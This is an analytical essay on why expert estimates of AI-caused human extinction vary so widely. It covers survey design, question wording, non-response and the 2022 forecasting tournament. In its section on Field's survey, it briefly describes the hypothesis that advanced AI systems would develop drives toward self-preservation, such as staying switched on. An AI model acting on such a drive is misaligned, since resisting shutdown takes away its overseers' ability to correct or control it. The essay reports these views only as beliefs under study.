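# Expert disagreement about AI extinction and what it says about the estimates

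## The argument from disagreement to unreliability

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all humans. Experts have been asked how probable this is in surveys, interviews and forecasting tournaments, and their estimates, known in the field as p(doom), vary widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero, as Field reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

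A disagreement between two famous people proves little, because they may have different events in mind, but estimates also differ widely when everyone answers the same question. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and generalists in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Vasco Grilo (2024) analyzed 163 of their answers in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. After excluding seven answers of exactly zero and converting the rest into a risk per year, he found that the 95th percentile was about 489,000 times the 5th. Over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100, those annual risks correspond to total risks of roughly 37% and one in a million.

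The dispute is over what follows from this spread of estimates. In July 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use such estimates. Their critics reply that honest estimates will vary widely when evidence is scarce, and that they still carry some information.

### What kind of number this is

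A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that states how strongly a person expects an event. It rests on judgment because there are no past human extinctions to count, whereas an insurer can count past car crashes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard way to arrive at a p(doom). Each person decides how to weigh the pace of AI development, the difficulty of controlling the systems and the competence of governments. Philosophers often explain subjective probabilities through bets, so 10% means being willing to pay ten cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens. The philosopher Nick Bostrom remarked in *Existential Risks* that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since there would be no chance of collecting either way.

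Dispersion is how far apart different people's estimates of the same probability are, which is different from how uncertain each person is. Ten people who all say 5% have no dispersion, but they are very uncertain if each admits that a year of study could take them to 0.1% or to 40%. Two people who say 0.01% and 50% have a lot of dispersion, even if neither expects ever to change their estimate.

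A person's own uncertainty can also add to the disagreement between people. Suppose someone thinks three views of AI are equally likely to be right, and the risk is 0.01% on one, 0.1% on another and 10% on the third. The average is about 3.4% and the middle value is 0.1%. Under probability theory and the usual rules for scoring forecasts, the average is the right number to report, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a footnote that the middle value may be closer to what most people mean by their "true belief". Two people with identical doubts could therefore report numbers that differ by a factor of more than thirty.

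Percentages also make gaps near zero look smaller than they are. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1−p), correct for this because equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by the same factor.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.001 (1 to 999) | −6.91 |
| 1% | 0.0101 (1 to 99) | −4.60 |
| 10% | 0.111 (1 to 9) | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 (1 to 1) | 0 |

Going from 0.1% to 1% is about as big a step on this scale as going from 10% to 50%. One in a million is at −13.8, and a probability of exactly zero is at minus infinity, where no evidence could shift it. Grilo called the seven zeros nonsensical for much the same reason, although he supposes those forecasters only meant "astronomically low".

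The event also needs a definition. Extinction means the death of all humans, or of nearly all by whatever threshold a study sets. In the 2022 tournament it meant a world population below 5,000, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. Existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defines it in *Existential Risk*, includes both premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, which would cover a surviving population that had lost control of its future for good. But the term excludes very late extinction. Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity must die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, and that extinction that late would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to decisions.

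Published lists of p(doom) figures often mix these events, and they mix time horizons as well. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* includes this caution with its own chart. The mixing may explain some of the gap between Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates. The tournament fixed both the threshold and the date, so the spread in its forecasts needs another explanation.

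### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Their case from disagreement has four premises, the last of which readers tend to skip.

1. The estimates differ too much. In the tournament the AI expert at the upper quartile gave 12%. The lower-quartile superforecaster (superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions) gave a figure that nobody can tell from zero on the organisers' graph. The two differ by a factor of at least 100.
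2. Discussion did not narrow the gap, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading one another.
3. No track record shows whom to trust. Skill at calling elections need not carry over to an event unlike any before it, and scores on everyday questions cannot expose a forecaster who habitually overstates tiny risks.
4. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and may not act on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

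They conclude that the numbers should not inform policy. In the same essay, they argue separately that there is no reference class (a set of similar past events from which to calculate a frequency) and no theory from which to deduce a probability.

If two estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of 10 or more. The spread alone doesn't show which one, and the other may be fairly accurate. The two obvious ways to find out are discussion and track records, and the argument's premises rule out both. The organisers agree about discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that over four months neither side materially moved the other. Later scoring has so far supported Narayanan and Kapoor on track records. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right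 and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that it found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

The step from "unreliable" to "unfit for policy" depends on the premise about justification. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise, and they accept that companies may find them useful. They worry about policies such as restricting openly released AI models, where the state would ask people who benefit from those models to give them up because of a speculative risk. A probability alone would not justify the restriction to those people. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone would ask for the evidence, and they think people debating AI have forgotten to ask. They looked for evidence in the written reasons that tournament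 participants gave, and found the kind of speculation anybody might offer about superintelligent machines, with no quantitative models behind it.

The premise also explains why the essay considers only one direction of error. Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why the estimates might be too high, such as the tendency of worried people to join the field. They treat reasons why the estimates might be too low as out of scope, because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions. This is defensible as political philosophy, but it fits poorly with their further claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about the same unprecedented event. They promise to argue for this claim in a later essay. Their own proposal, that governments prefer measures that help across a range of risk levels, does not depend on the claim.

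### The reading from scarce evidence

Molly Hickman, who had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and was by then at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered them the next month in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024). She accepts that the estimates span the whole scale and says we should expect them to. A person's estimate depends on the information they have, what they have seen of the world, and how they interpret it, and these differ where evidence does not force agreement.

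Her main complaint is that people who give up numbers still make judgments about the future, but in words that others misread. She cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers attached very different probabilities to the same stock phrases. Narayanan and Kapoor's own "negligible" is such a phrase. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), gave the same reason for putting existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at more than 10% instead of calling it a "significant risk". He wrote that a number makes disagreement more productive. An anecdote that Narayanan and Kapoor tell against quantification arguably supports Carlsmith. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They reply that this is about a thousand times too high for the label, a comparison they could make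 only because she had given a number.

Some decisions have to be made before better evidence is available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this situation to that of the engineers who warned NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, who also had no large statistical trials. Because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers routinely work with imprecise, contested probabilities from experts.

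*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the sceptical pseudonymous blogger titotal, gives the most detailed explanation of why careful people's estimates differ so much. Somebody guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is between a few thousand and a few billion, which limits the possible error. Nobody has comparable limits for the probability of an extinction. Ignorance can also push an estimate upwards. A person who knows nothing about volcanoes may think it humble to give the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a caldera-forming eruption within fifty years, when the scientific figure is about 1 in 14,000, some 700 times lower.

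Many people reach a p(doom) by splitting the path to disaster into steps and multiplying the chances, which can turn moderate disagreements into large ones. If there are five steps, and one person gives each a 90% chance while another gives each 36%, they end at 59% and 0.6%. That is a factor of nearly 100, the same gap as in Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise, although neither person gave an extreme estimate for any one step. The gap is this large only because the same person is more pessimistic at every step. If the more pessimistic person varied at random from step to step, the differences would partly cancel, and a factor of about 8 would be more typical. Large gaps of this kind therefore suggest that the two people disagree about something that affects all the steps, such as how technology or institutions generally behave.

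titotal explains the spread but does not side with Hickman. He concludes that the estimates are "not informative" and more likely to confuse than to help. He also describes how agreement can mislead. If one respected thinker says 5% and others defer, 5% becomes the moderate position without any new evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar in future tournaments, where forecasters may start from the published medians. A narrow spread would therefore have been poor evidence that the estimates are reliable. The wide spread is also weaker evidence of unreliability than it first appears.

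Hickman needs to do more than explain why the estimates vary, since guesses with no connection to the world would vary too. She links extinction to nearer events. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, while the worried person sees an 80% chance. If the attack happens, the sceptic should change their estimate of extinction a lot and the worried person hardly at all.

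She calls the sceptic's rise from one in a million to one in a thousand a tenfold update, but it is a thousandfold one. The laws of probability rule out an update that large here, because an event to which someone gave a 1% chance can multiply their estimate by at most 100. The example works with a true tenfold rise, to one in 100,000. The sceptic then moves by 2.3 in log-odds, and the worried person, who goes from 10% to 10.2%, moves by about 0.02. Someone who estimates the chance of a remote catastrophe, and of what might come before it, is committed to reacting in particular ways to events that people will live to see.

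Hickman adds a case where forecasts moved toward the truth. In December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February it was 70%, while newspapers were still printing confident denials, and Russia invaded on 24 February. However, that question resolved within weeks, and troop movements kept supplying new evidence. Hickman puts less weight on the exact distribution of p(doom) figures than on the precursors of disaster that forecasters identify. This is more cautious than defending the figures as they stand.

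### Three meanings of "no information"

Critics who call the estimates uninformative can mean any of three claims, and different evidence is relevant to each. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, helps to distinguish them. Here the evidence is the experts' estimates, and the hypothesis is that AI will cause extinction unless governments act.

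The estimates might be unrelated to the truth. If so, experts would have given the same numbers whether or not the danger was real. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and nobody should change their mind on hearing the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view when they write that the tournament's medians mostly reflect how much different samples of people worry. But disagreement alone cannot show that the estimates are unrelated to the truth. If half the members of a panel judge well and half guess wildly, their estimates will vary enormously but still contain a good deal of information.

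Or the estimates might have some connection with the truth but still be too noisy to guide a choice. Suppose an official starts at 1% and the estimates have a likelihood ratio of 2. Her odds rise from 1:99 to 2:99, which is just under 2%. If she would support a burdensome restriction only above 10%, the estimates don't change her decision, and it would take a ratio above 11 to do so. But if a minor precaution becomes worthwhile at 1.5%, the same estimates are enough to justify it. Whether the estimates are too noisy therefore depends on the decision as well as the forecasters. The claim that they are too noisy is probably the closest to titotal's view, since he grants that they are not completely made up.

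The remaining possibility is that nobody can tell whether the estimates have any connection with the truth. The likelihood ratio might be 1 or 3, and there is no set of past cases from which to calculate it. Narayanan and Kapoor's premises support this claim best, because large gaps, fruitless discussion and missing track records are all failures to establish whom to believe. This uncertainty matters less to a private person, who can pick a ratio between 1 and 3 and adjust their beliefs slightly, than to a government that has to defend a restriction to the people it burdens. The government cannot show them that the ratio is above 1 unless someone finds a way to test these forecasters before the outcome is known.

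## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of question wording

Two people can give different probabilities because they expect different futures or because they understood the question differently. Some survey designers help to separate these causes by giving different wordings of a question to randomly chosen groups of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed researchers who had published AI papers this way in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

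### Four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They looked for everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They emailed 18,459 working addresses and offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and 2,778 people (15%) took part. In 2022 they had invited a random half of those who had published at two of the conferences, and 738 people (17%) took part.

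Each participant in 2023 got one of three questions about extinction. The basic question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe" disempowerment of the human species. This outcome is broader than extinction and close to existential catastrophe. The control question asked about the same outcome but specified a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question repeated the basic one and added "within the next 100 years". The shares in the last column come from the peer-reviewed account of both rounds by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

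| Question | 2022: median, mean | 2023: median, mean | 2023: answers of 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 5%, 15.7% (149 people) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321 people) | 47% |
| Control | 10%, 20.5% (162 people) | 10%, 19.4% (661 people) | 51% |
| 100-year | not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655 people) | 41% |

The means are two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. For the basic question in 2023, the quartiles were 19 percentage points apart. The lower quartile cannot exceed the median of 5%, so the upper quartile must be between 19% and 24%. Since people favour round numbers, the quartiles were most likely 1% and 20%.

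All respondents also assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The options ranged from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction given as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The median probability for the worst option was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Few respondents were purely optimistic or pessimistic. Nearly half of those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones still gave the worst option at least 5%.

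AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, reports that the team invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. The team analysed 1,580 of these after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the basic question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three questions, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more and 26% answered 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for a survey that matches this one in date and median, and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything".

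Opinions changed less than the doubled median suggests. About 47% of all answers to the three questions were 10% or higher in 2023, and 51% were a year later. If most people answer either 5% or 10% rather than a number in between, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as more than half of the answers are 10% or higher.

These answers were nearly two years old when they appeared. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey of researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic. But these preferences do not show how likely researchers think extinction is, because someone who puts the chance at 1% may want to slow down and someone who puts it at 20% may not.

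The Forecasting Research Institute now also questions a standing panel of experts. Much of this work concerns nearer harms. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, experts see a roughly 25% chance that rapid AI progress would go along with two more of the eight largest democracies turning authoritarian by 2040. In late spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. That is about 800 million deaths, a much lower threshold than extinction, so the answers are not directly comparable with those of AI Impacts.

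*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the same basic question. The models probably learned from text that discusses these surveys, so their agreement with the latest human median adds little independent evidence.

### What the worried and the unworried have read

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people to find out which beliefs lie behind different levels of concern, and received 111 replies. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the conferences that AI Impacts uses. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of a Cambridge AI safety programme, who made up most of the survey's safety researchers. Participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree)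 to 5 (strongly agree), so this part of the survey measured concern without asking for probabilities.

The ratings fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The average rating for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among people in industry.

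The evidence fits a range of opinion about as well as it fits the two distinct worldviews Field describes. The diagram of the clusters links any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25, but a correlation of 0.25 means that one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The worldviews also overlap, since 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

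Participants who were less concerned tended to know less about the ideas safety researchers use. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as staying switched on. About 63% of participants had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, which cannot be right if 37% knew at least a little about it. The most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning methods.

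Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining their concepts. That would help if reading the arguments makes people worry, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to seek out the arguments. The sample isn't enough to settle this, and it includes very few safety researchers. Their nine average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were seven of these researchers.

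The AI Impacts surveys have a larger sample and ask for probabilities, and there the link looks weaker. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She reports that people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% in 2023, the same as all respondents. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Unfamiliarity with the subject therefore doesn't explain why so many researchers' estimates are well below 5%, or why so many are well above it.

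### Estimates quoted from individuals

News reports often illustrate the disagreement with extreme estimates, such as LeCun's and Yampolskiy's. Surveys are better evidence than such quotations, mainly because whoever runs a survey chooses whom to ask before knowing their answers. Journalists look for people with striking views, and those people are more willing to talk.

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, recently filmed a series of interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, notes that the interviewers call the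 sample unrepresentative. They approached people through their own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and safety teams are over-represented.

Missing definitions and deadlines can also make quoted figures seem to agree when they do not. Insider.gr reports that in September 2026 the head of a safety team at Anthropic publicly said AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within the next decade. That claim is much stronger than an answer of 10% to the AI Impacts survey's basic question, which has no deadline and includes disempowerment as well as extinction.

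A small survey can have the same weakness as a set of quotations. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for catastrophe very weak. A third group said too little is known to give an estimate.

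That last answer is hard to detect in the AI Impacts data, because people who hold this view can only skip the question or write a number anyway. Respondents answered an average of 96% of the questions they saw, so the surveys can't show how many of them regard their own number as meaningful.

### What changed when the wording changed

The control question drew higher answers than the basic one. Its median was 10% against 5%, and in 2023 its mean was 3.2 points higher. With samples of that size, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred surveys, and the 2022 answers differed in the same direction. The control question's answers should have been lower or equal, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. No respondent saw both questions, so no individual was inconsistent. Perhaps naming a specific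 cause made disaster easier to imagine.

Limiting the question to 100 years had a smaller effect, lowering the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% and leaving the median at 5%. Either most respondents think the danger will come within a century if it comes at all, or they paid little attention to the limit.

These wording effects are small compared with the disagreement among people who answered the same question. The three means in 2023 were within five percentage points of each other, while the standard deviation within each group, a measure of how far individual answers typically fall from the mean, was between 22 and 26 points. The choice of question accounts for about 0.6% of the total variance in the answers, calculated from the published figures. Variance gives little weight to the difference between an answer of 0.1% and one of 1%, so this calculation mostly describes disagreement at the higher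 end.

Format had a larger effect than phrasing. When people had to divide 100% among five outcomes, the mean for the worst outcome was 9%, little more than half the mean for the basic question. It was lower even though this question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist and its worst category isn't limited to extinction and disempowerment, both of which might be expected to raise the mean. Having to leave room for four other outcomes may have lowered the highest answers.

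The same researchers were much more sensitive to wording when they forecast dates. In 2023 their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but put the same chance for every occupation at 2116, although an occupation would seem to be a bundle of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field, cites this gap as a framing effect. Grace and colleagues also changed only the form of the answer. People who named a year for each of several probabilities put the 50% chance 17 years away, while people who named a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away. The similar answers to the three extinction questions may therefore just mean that the three are nearly the same question, not that AI researchers are immune to framing.

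Comparing separate surveys cannot isolate the effect of wording, because too much else differs between them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted form of the basic question, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The adapted question added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and people chose from ranges such as 40–60% instead of writing a number. They also came from a different population than the surveyed researchers, had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and answered more than two years later. Any of these differences could have raised the mean.

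### From 5% to one in 15 million

The largest effect of wording appeared among members of the public. Alongside the 2022 tournament, its organisers asked college graduates about the risk of extinction. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they first read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. In log-odds the drop is 13.6, about four times the distance between 1% and 20%.

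The organisers had changed two things at once, the examples and the form of the answer. To separate them, they would have needed four groups:

- percentages without examples
- percentages with examples
- "1 in X" without examples
- "1 in X" with examples

The comparison included only the first and the last, so the whole effect could come from the examples, the answer format, or both.

How to read the lower figure depends on whether the answer format or the examples caused the difference. A percentage box encourages whole numbers from 0 to 100, so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 5% because it looks small on that scale. If this caused the difference, the lower figure might be closer to what people believe. But the examples may have lowered people's estimates. Someone who thinks human extinction is less likely than being struck by lightning has to write a number larger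 than 300,000, however vague their view of AI. In that case the questionnaire would have shaped the lower figure as much as the higher one.

This is the best evidence in the surveys for the view that such numbers carry no information. The change of format taught the graduates nothing about AI, yet their typical answer fell from a probability that would alarm any government to one low enough to ignore. A defender of the estimates can reply that the format may change the size of the answers without changing their order. If the people who give the highest percentages also give the highest probabilities in the "1 in X" format, their answers reflect a real difference in belief, although nobody could say what probability it corresponds to.

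It is unknown whether experts would react the same way. Grace and colleagues think that training in AI and quantitative work may protect their respondents to some extent. In defending the surveys, Grace also argues that someone who really guesses 0.0001% but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. This answers the objection about rounding well, but it is a weaker answer to the possibility that people have no particular number in mind and take one from the scale.

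She also argues that if examples of rare events corrected people's estimates, those who had thought longest about AI risk would have met such examples and would give lower numbers, but they give somewhat higher ones. However, people often think about a risk for a long time because it worries them, so this comparison doesn't show how the examples would change a given person's estimate. As of October 2025, AI Impacts knew of only one observation of the effect. A replication with AI researchers, using all four groups, would be better evidence than either side's arguments.

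### Who did not answer

The response rate in 2023 was 15%, so nonrespondents could in principle overturn any result. On the basic question, 47% of respondents, or about 7% of everyone invited, answered 10% or more. Without assumptions about the nonrespondents, the share of all invited researchers who would answer 10% or more could be anywhere from 7% to 92%. The published results describe AI researchers in general only if those who replied resemble those who did not.

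To reduce selection bias, AI Impacts described the survey's topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, although the invitation linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so committed campaigners cannot have made up much of the sample. Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so the lower response rate in Asia would, if anything, have lowered the overall figure.

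These comparisons can't show what the people who didn't respond think. Some people do refuse because of their opinions. When AI Impacts invited non-respondents in 2024 to explain themselves, only 12 did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Portfolio also reports that the fourth round probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, since those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts gets its names.

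Critics have also suggested that unworried people quit the survey when they reach questions about extinction. This could have had little effect on the 2023 results, because 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. In Grace's worst case, the least concerned 5% dropped out and another 5% skipped the question, and the median is still 5%. Dropouts could have had more effect in 2022, when only 73% finished. If everyone who left had been less worried than everyone who stayed, the true median that year would have been at about the 31st percentile of the recorded answers, which could be well below 5%.

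Non-response is a more serious problem for the median than for the spread. If worried people are more likely to reply, the sample contains too many high answers, but the high and low answers still all came from published AI researchers.

### Rounding and deadlines

Rounding can hide disagreement as well as exaggerate it. Grace would not be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers stood for tiny fractions of a percent. If one person believes 0.01% and another believes 1%, and both write "1", their answers look identical even though their beliefs differ by 4.6 in log-odds, more than the gap between 1% and 20%. Whole percentages suit people who think the risk is between 1% and 50%. For everyone below that range, the AI Impacts data probably understate how far apart researchers are. This may partly explain why the tournament, whose participants often gave small fractions of a percent, produced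 a much wider spread in relative terms.

Experts who agree about the risk could still give different estimates if they are asked about different periods. If the risk were the same every year, 5% over a century would be about 1.3% over 25 years and 0.5% over ten. Estimates from a survey that stops at 2050 and one that covers a century might therefore differ by a factor of about four for this reason alone. The factor would be smaller if the risk is concentrated in the next few decades, and larger if it comes late. Different deadlines can't explain the differences within a single survey, where everyone had the same deadline.

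### How much of the spread could come from wording

If a change in wording multiplies everyone's estimate by the same factor, the median changes but the ratios between their estimates do not. The experiment with lightning odds shows how much wording can shift estimates overall, at least among the public. Wording can explain the spread of estimates only if it affects some people more than others.

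The phrase about disempowerment might explain some of the spread in answers. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. One researcher may count only outcomes in which nearly everyone dies, while another includes a future in which people live comfortably but machines make every important decision. If both give 2% to extinction, and the second adds 18% for loss of control, they will answer 2% and 20% even though they agree about extinction. A difference that large would cover much of the distance between the quartiles.

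Differences in how respondents understood the question are unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because the tournament's forecasts were far apart even under a fixed definition. Experts also disagree widely about AI when there is little room for misunderstanding. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel said in 2025 about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. The odds at 81% are ten times the odds at 30%. The quartiles of the latest AI Impacts survey were 1% and 25%, and the odds at those two figures differ by a factor of 33. The comparison is loose because the people and the subjects differ, but it suggests that much of the gap on extinction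 would remain even if every respondent had understood the question in the same way.

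## The 2022 tournament and the lack of convergence

A survey records what experts think before they have debated one another. If they disagree mainly because each has overlooked something that others know, a long debate should bring their estimates closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this from June to October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The organisers recall in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* that they had expected participants to update on one another's views, but their full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), describes "minimal convergence of beliefs".

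### How the tournament worked

Forecasting tournaments usually pay people for accuracy, but this is little use for questions that won't be resolved until 2100. A few months before the XPT, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described how feedback on accuracy is slow and how hard it is to find earlier events that could stand in for the final outcome. The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock then ran the XPT with colleagues and paid participants for other things as well as accuracy.

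Karger explained the design in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The superforecasters came from Tetlock's earlier tournaments. To find experts, the organisers wrote to people in universities, companies and think tanks who worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change, and asked their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by publications and work history. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. It is not known which larger group the XPT's experts represent, whereas AI Impacts started from a defined population of published authors.

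Some published accounts divide the 169 participants into 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and others the reverse. The dropout figures indicate that there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) puts dropout at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison by the language model Claude of two versions of the organisers' paper, quotes the published version's count of 72 superforecasters and 39 experts who completed every stage. If there had been 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, dropout would have been 10% and 56%.

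There were four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

All participants had to forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as the cost of training the largest AI systems. They explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set money aside to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030.

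The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about 2100. Participants first gave their own forecasts, which were unpaid, and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, earning money if they came close. Researchers call accuracy on the second task intersubjective accuracy. How well the method works depends on whose answers people have to predict. Someone guessing a random stranger's answer to a difficult question may do best by saying 50%, whatever the truth is. If the group consists of careful forecasters, a good way to predict their answer is to think carefully about the question.

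Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers soon became known. They paid one group of 500 for accuracy, paid another 500 for predicting what superforecasters would say, and gave a third group no such incentive. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third. But superforecasters have a record on short-run questions and nobody has one on extinction by 2100, so the experiment can't show that accurately predicting their opinion on extinction would give an accurate estimate of the risk.

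### The forecasts

The tournament's AI figures, here and in most reports about it, are participants' own forecasts, given without payment. Besides extinction, the organisers asked about catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Group | AI extinction by 2100: first-stage median | Final median | Final quartiles | AI catastrophe by 2100: median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
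| AI experts | 6% | 3% | 0.25% and 12% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | near zero and 1% | 2.13% |

The individual answers cover a much wider range than the quartiles, from exactly zero to more than a third, as Grilo's analysis showed.

The difference between AI experts and superforecasters explains only part of the disagreement in the tournament, although commentators often present the result as one group against the other. The AI experts' upper and lower quartiles are 4.0 apart in log-odds, while the two groups' medians are 2.1 apart. At least a quarter of the AI experts also gave lower estimates than the median superforecaster, since the experts' lower quartile was 0.25% and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

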